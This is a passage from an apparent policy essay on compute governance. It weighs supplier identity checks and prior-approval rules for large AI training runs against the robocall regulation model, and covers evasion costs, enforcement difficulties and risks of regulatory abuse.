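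Evasion would also cost the developer far more than it costs most scam callers. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training as other work cut its speed by 28% to 69%. If the developer lost half its speed, its 90-day project would take 180 days and cost $86.4 million, and investigators would have twice as long to notice it.

A strong reply from sceptics is that the dangerous project may not need 10,000 chips. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that controls on computing miss their target if better algorithms make dangerous capabilities possible with modest resources. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller projects but also many more lawful customers, until the supplier had the same problem as a phone company with millions of subscribers. The paper also warns that officials with the power to cut off computing could use it against companies they dislike.

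Regulators would find it hard to know whether the checks were working. Researchers still disagree about how much the robocall duties reduced illegal calls, even with data from complaints, decoy phone lines and monthly estimates of call volume. Training runs, unlike calls, have no recipients who could complain. A regulator could test whether resellers check identities by sending investigators to rent chips under false names. Egan and Heim also suggest searching the dark web for undisclosed resale. Neither method would reveal how many dangerous projects had gone unnoticed.

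For the gravest risks, then, suppliers would have to check before training begins. Heim and colleagues describe a rule under which a provider would refuse computing above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained any approval it needed. Robocall enforcement mostly comes later, since a listed provider can send calls until someone reports a problem. Prior approval would delay lawful developers, and at $480,000 a day they would object to a slow regulator. It would be tolerable only if the threshold affected few of them and the government answered quickly.
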